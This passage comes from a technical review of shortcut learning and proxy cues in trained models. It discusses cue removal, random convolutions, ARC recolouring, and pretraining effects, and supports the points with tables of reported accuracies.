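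3. Change the encoding and measure all the cues again. If colour was the most available cue and is now gone, the next one may be size rather than the intended cue.
4. Train several seeds. If one run in ten learns the proxy, three runs will miss the problem 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
5. Run cue-conflict tests for every pair of cues, in more than one version. Five cues make ten pairs, and the red-line and green-line tests gave opposite impressions of the same maze agents.
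6. Check performance on the ordinary task, and compare the new encoding with the old one plus some training examples that separate the cues.

The evidence for the second step comes from image classifiers, so agents still need to be tested. The measurements made before training can help decide what to test.

### When the designer doesn't know the proxy

A serious objection to removing or weakening a cue is that a designer who could identify the proxy in advance would already have solved most of the problem. For example, nobody would have removed the opponent from Pong without first discovering that agents followed its paddle.

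The objection is weaker against the other two methods. To strengthen the intended cue, the designer only has to know what it is. A gap in the position IDs, for example, makes roles easier to tell apart whatever proxy the model would otherwise have learned. To vary the input at random, the designer has to know which changes don't affect the right answer, but one random convolution can vary many possible colour and texture cues at once.

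Knowing which changes are harmless can be difficult too. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) treats recolouring as harmless for all ARC puzzles. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 500 ARC-AGI-2 tasks and ruled out recolouring altogether in 80. In 324, they kept at least one colour fixed because it had a special meaning, such as marking an axis. They settled every task by hand because automated checks allowed some harmful recolourings and rejected some harmless ones.

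These positions conflict less than they seem to. If software recolours the demonstrations and the test grid in the same way, a solver can still work out from the demonstrations that, say, blue now marks the axis, but recolouring only one example changes the rule. Regret-based training avoids much of this work by selecting levels in which the agent fails, although such levels must exist and have the right reward.

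### What removing a cue can cost

Proxy cues are often useful, so an encoding that suppresses them can hurt performance. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet on several styles of picture and tested it on a style left out of fine-tuning. Random convolutions raised its accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 72.0%, but lowered it on photographs from 86.8% to 81.8%. Hermann and colleagues also found a general trade-off between shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet. Freinschlag and colleagues found that making symbols interchangeable hurt performance on mazes, where a wall and a starting point mean different things.

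Removing one cue may also lead a model to rely on another that is just as wrong. Lee and colleagues considered this risk for tasks in which colour matters, and tested a CoinRun level with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. Agents trained with random convolutions still did well, and they suggest that the agents used other information, such as the coins' location. They count this as a success, which it was in that level, but the level's layout never changed. If their explanation is right, the agents had replaced the intended cue with a shortcut that would fail if the coins moved. The masks that hid the riverbanks in *River Raid* seem to have caused a similar problem.

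A random convolution preserves relations between colours better than the colours themselves. Lee and colleagues point out that in a game where keys open doors of the same colour, the convolution changes the key and the door alike, so the agent can still match them.

### Whether pretraining makes encoding matter less

Most models now start from a network that has already trained on a large, varied collection of data. Such a network might have learned so many cues that the encoding of a later, smaller dataset makes little difference. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they used random convolutions in pretraining, in fine-tuning, or in both:

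| Pretraining on ImageNet | Fine-tuning | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 86.8% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary | Random convolutions | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Random convolutions | Ordinary | 84.5% | 69.2% |
| Random convolutions | Random convolutions | 85.2% | 76.1% |

Changing the images only in pretraining produced most of the gain on sketches, even though fine-tuning used ordinary images. Much of the encoding's effect therefore came from a stage that the person fine-tuning a model usually doesn't control. AlexNet is small by current standards, and ImageNet is narrow compared with the data used to train current models, so the result may not hold for those models.

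Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, found a similar pattern with text. They trained versions of BERT on up to about 1 GB of text and usually got the best results by randomising token splits in both pretraining and fine-tuning. With little fine-tuning data, randomising the splits only in fine-tuning could do worse than never randomising them. Changing the encoding late can therefore conflict with what the model has already learned. GPT-5.2's lower scores on ARC puzzles written in symbols also suggest that encoding still matters after broad pretraining.

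### Whether more varied data would do better

Data that separates the cues addresses the problem directly, and in some experiments it worked better than changing the encoding. Having the cues separated in about 1% of levels was enough to overcome six dish channels. Examples with swapped roles protected Llama from prompt injection better than a position gap did.

The benefit of random encodings can also shrink as the dataset grows. In English–French translation, applying BPE-dropout to both languages raised the BLEU score by 1.5 points with 250,000 sentence pairs and by 0.5 with 4 million. With 16 million, it lowered the score by 0.7, although applying it only to the source language still raised the score by about 0.5.

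Lee and colleagues made a direct comparison and got the opposite result. They trained agents to find objects in a 3D maze and a robot arm to lift a block, then changed how the surroundings looked. The middle column shows results for agents that saw 16 differently decorated mazes or 25 combinations of table and block.

| Task | One appearance | 16 or 25 appearances | One appearance with random convolutions |
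|---|---|---|---|
| 3D maze | 55.4 | 218.3 | 358.2 |
| Robot arm | 59.2 | 168.8 | 356.8 |

The scores in the middle column varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 99 and 156, but the advantage of random convolutions is large. A random convolution can produce a practically unlimited number of appearances, so it could also count as a way of making the data more varied. It takes much less work than building new environments.

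Changing only what an image looks like can't separate every proxy from the intended goal. In CoinRun, for example, no recolouring can separate reaching the coin from going right. Mirroring half of the levels, along with the left and right controls, would stop "go right" from working. But an agent could still learn to run from its starting point to the far end, and the designer would have to move the coin to rule that out.
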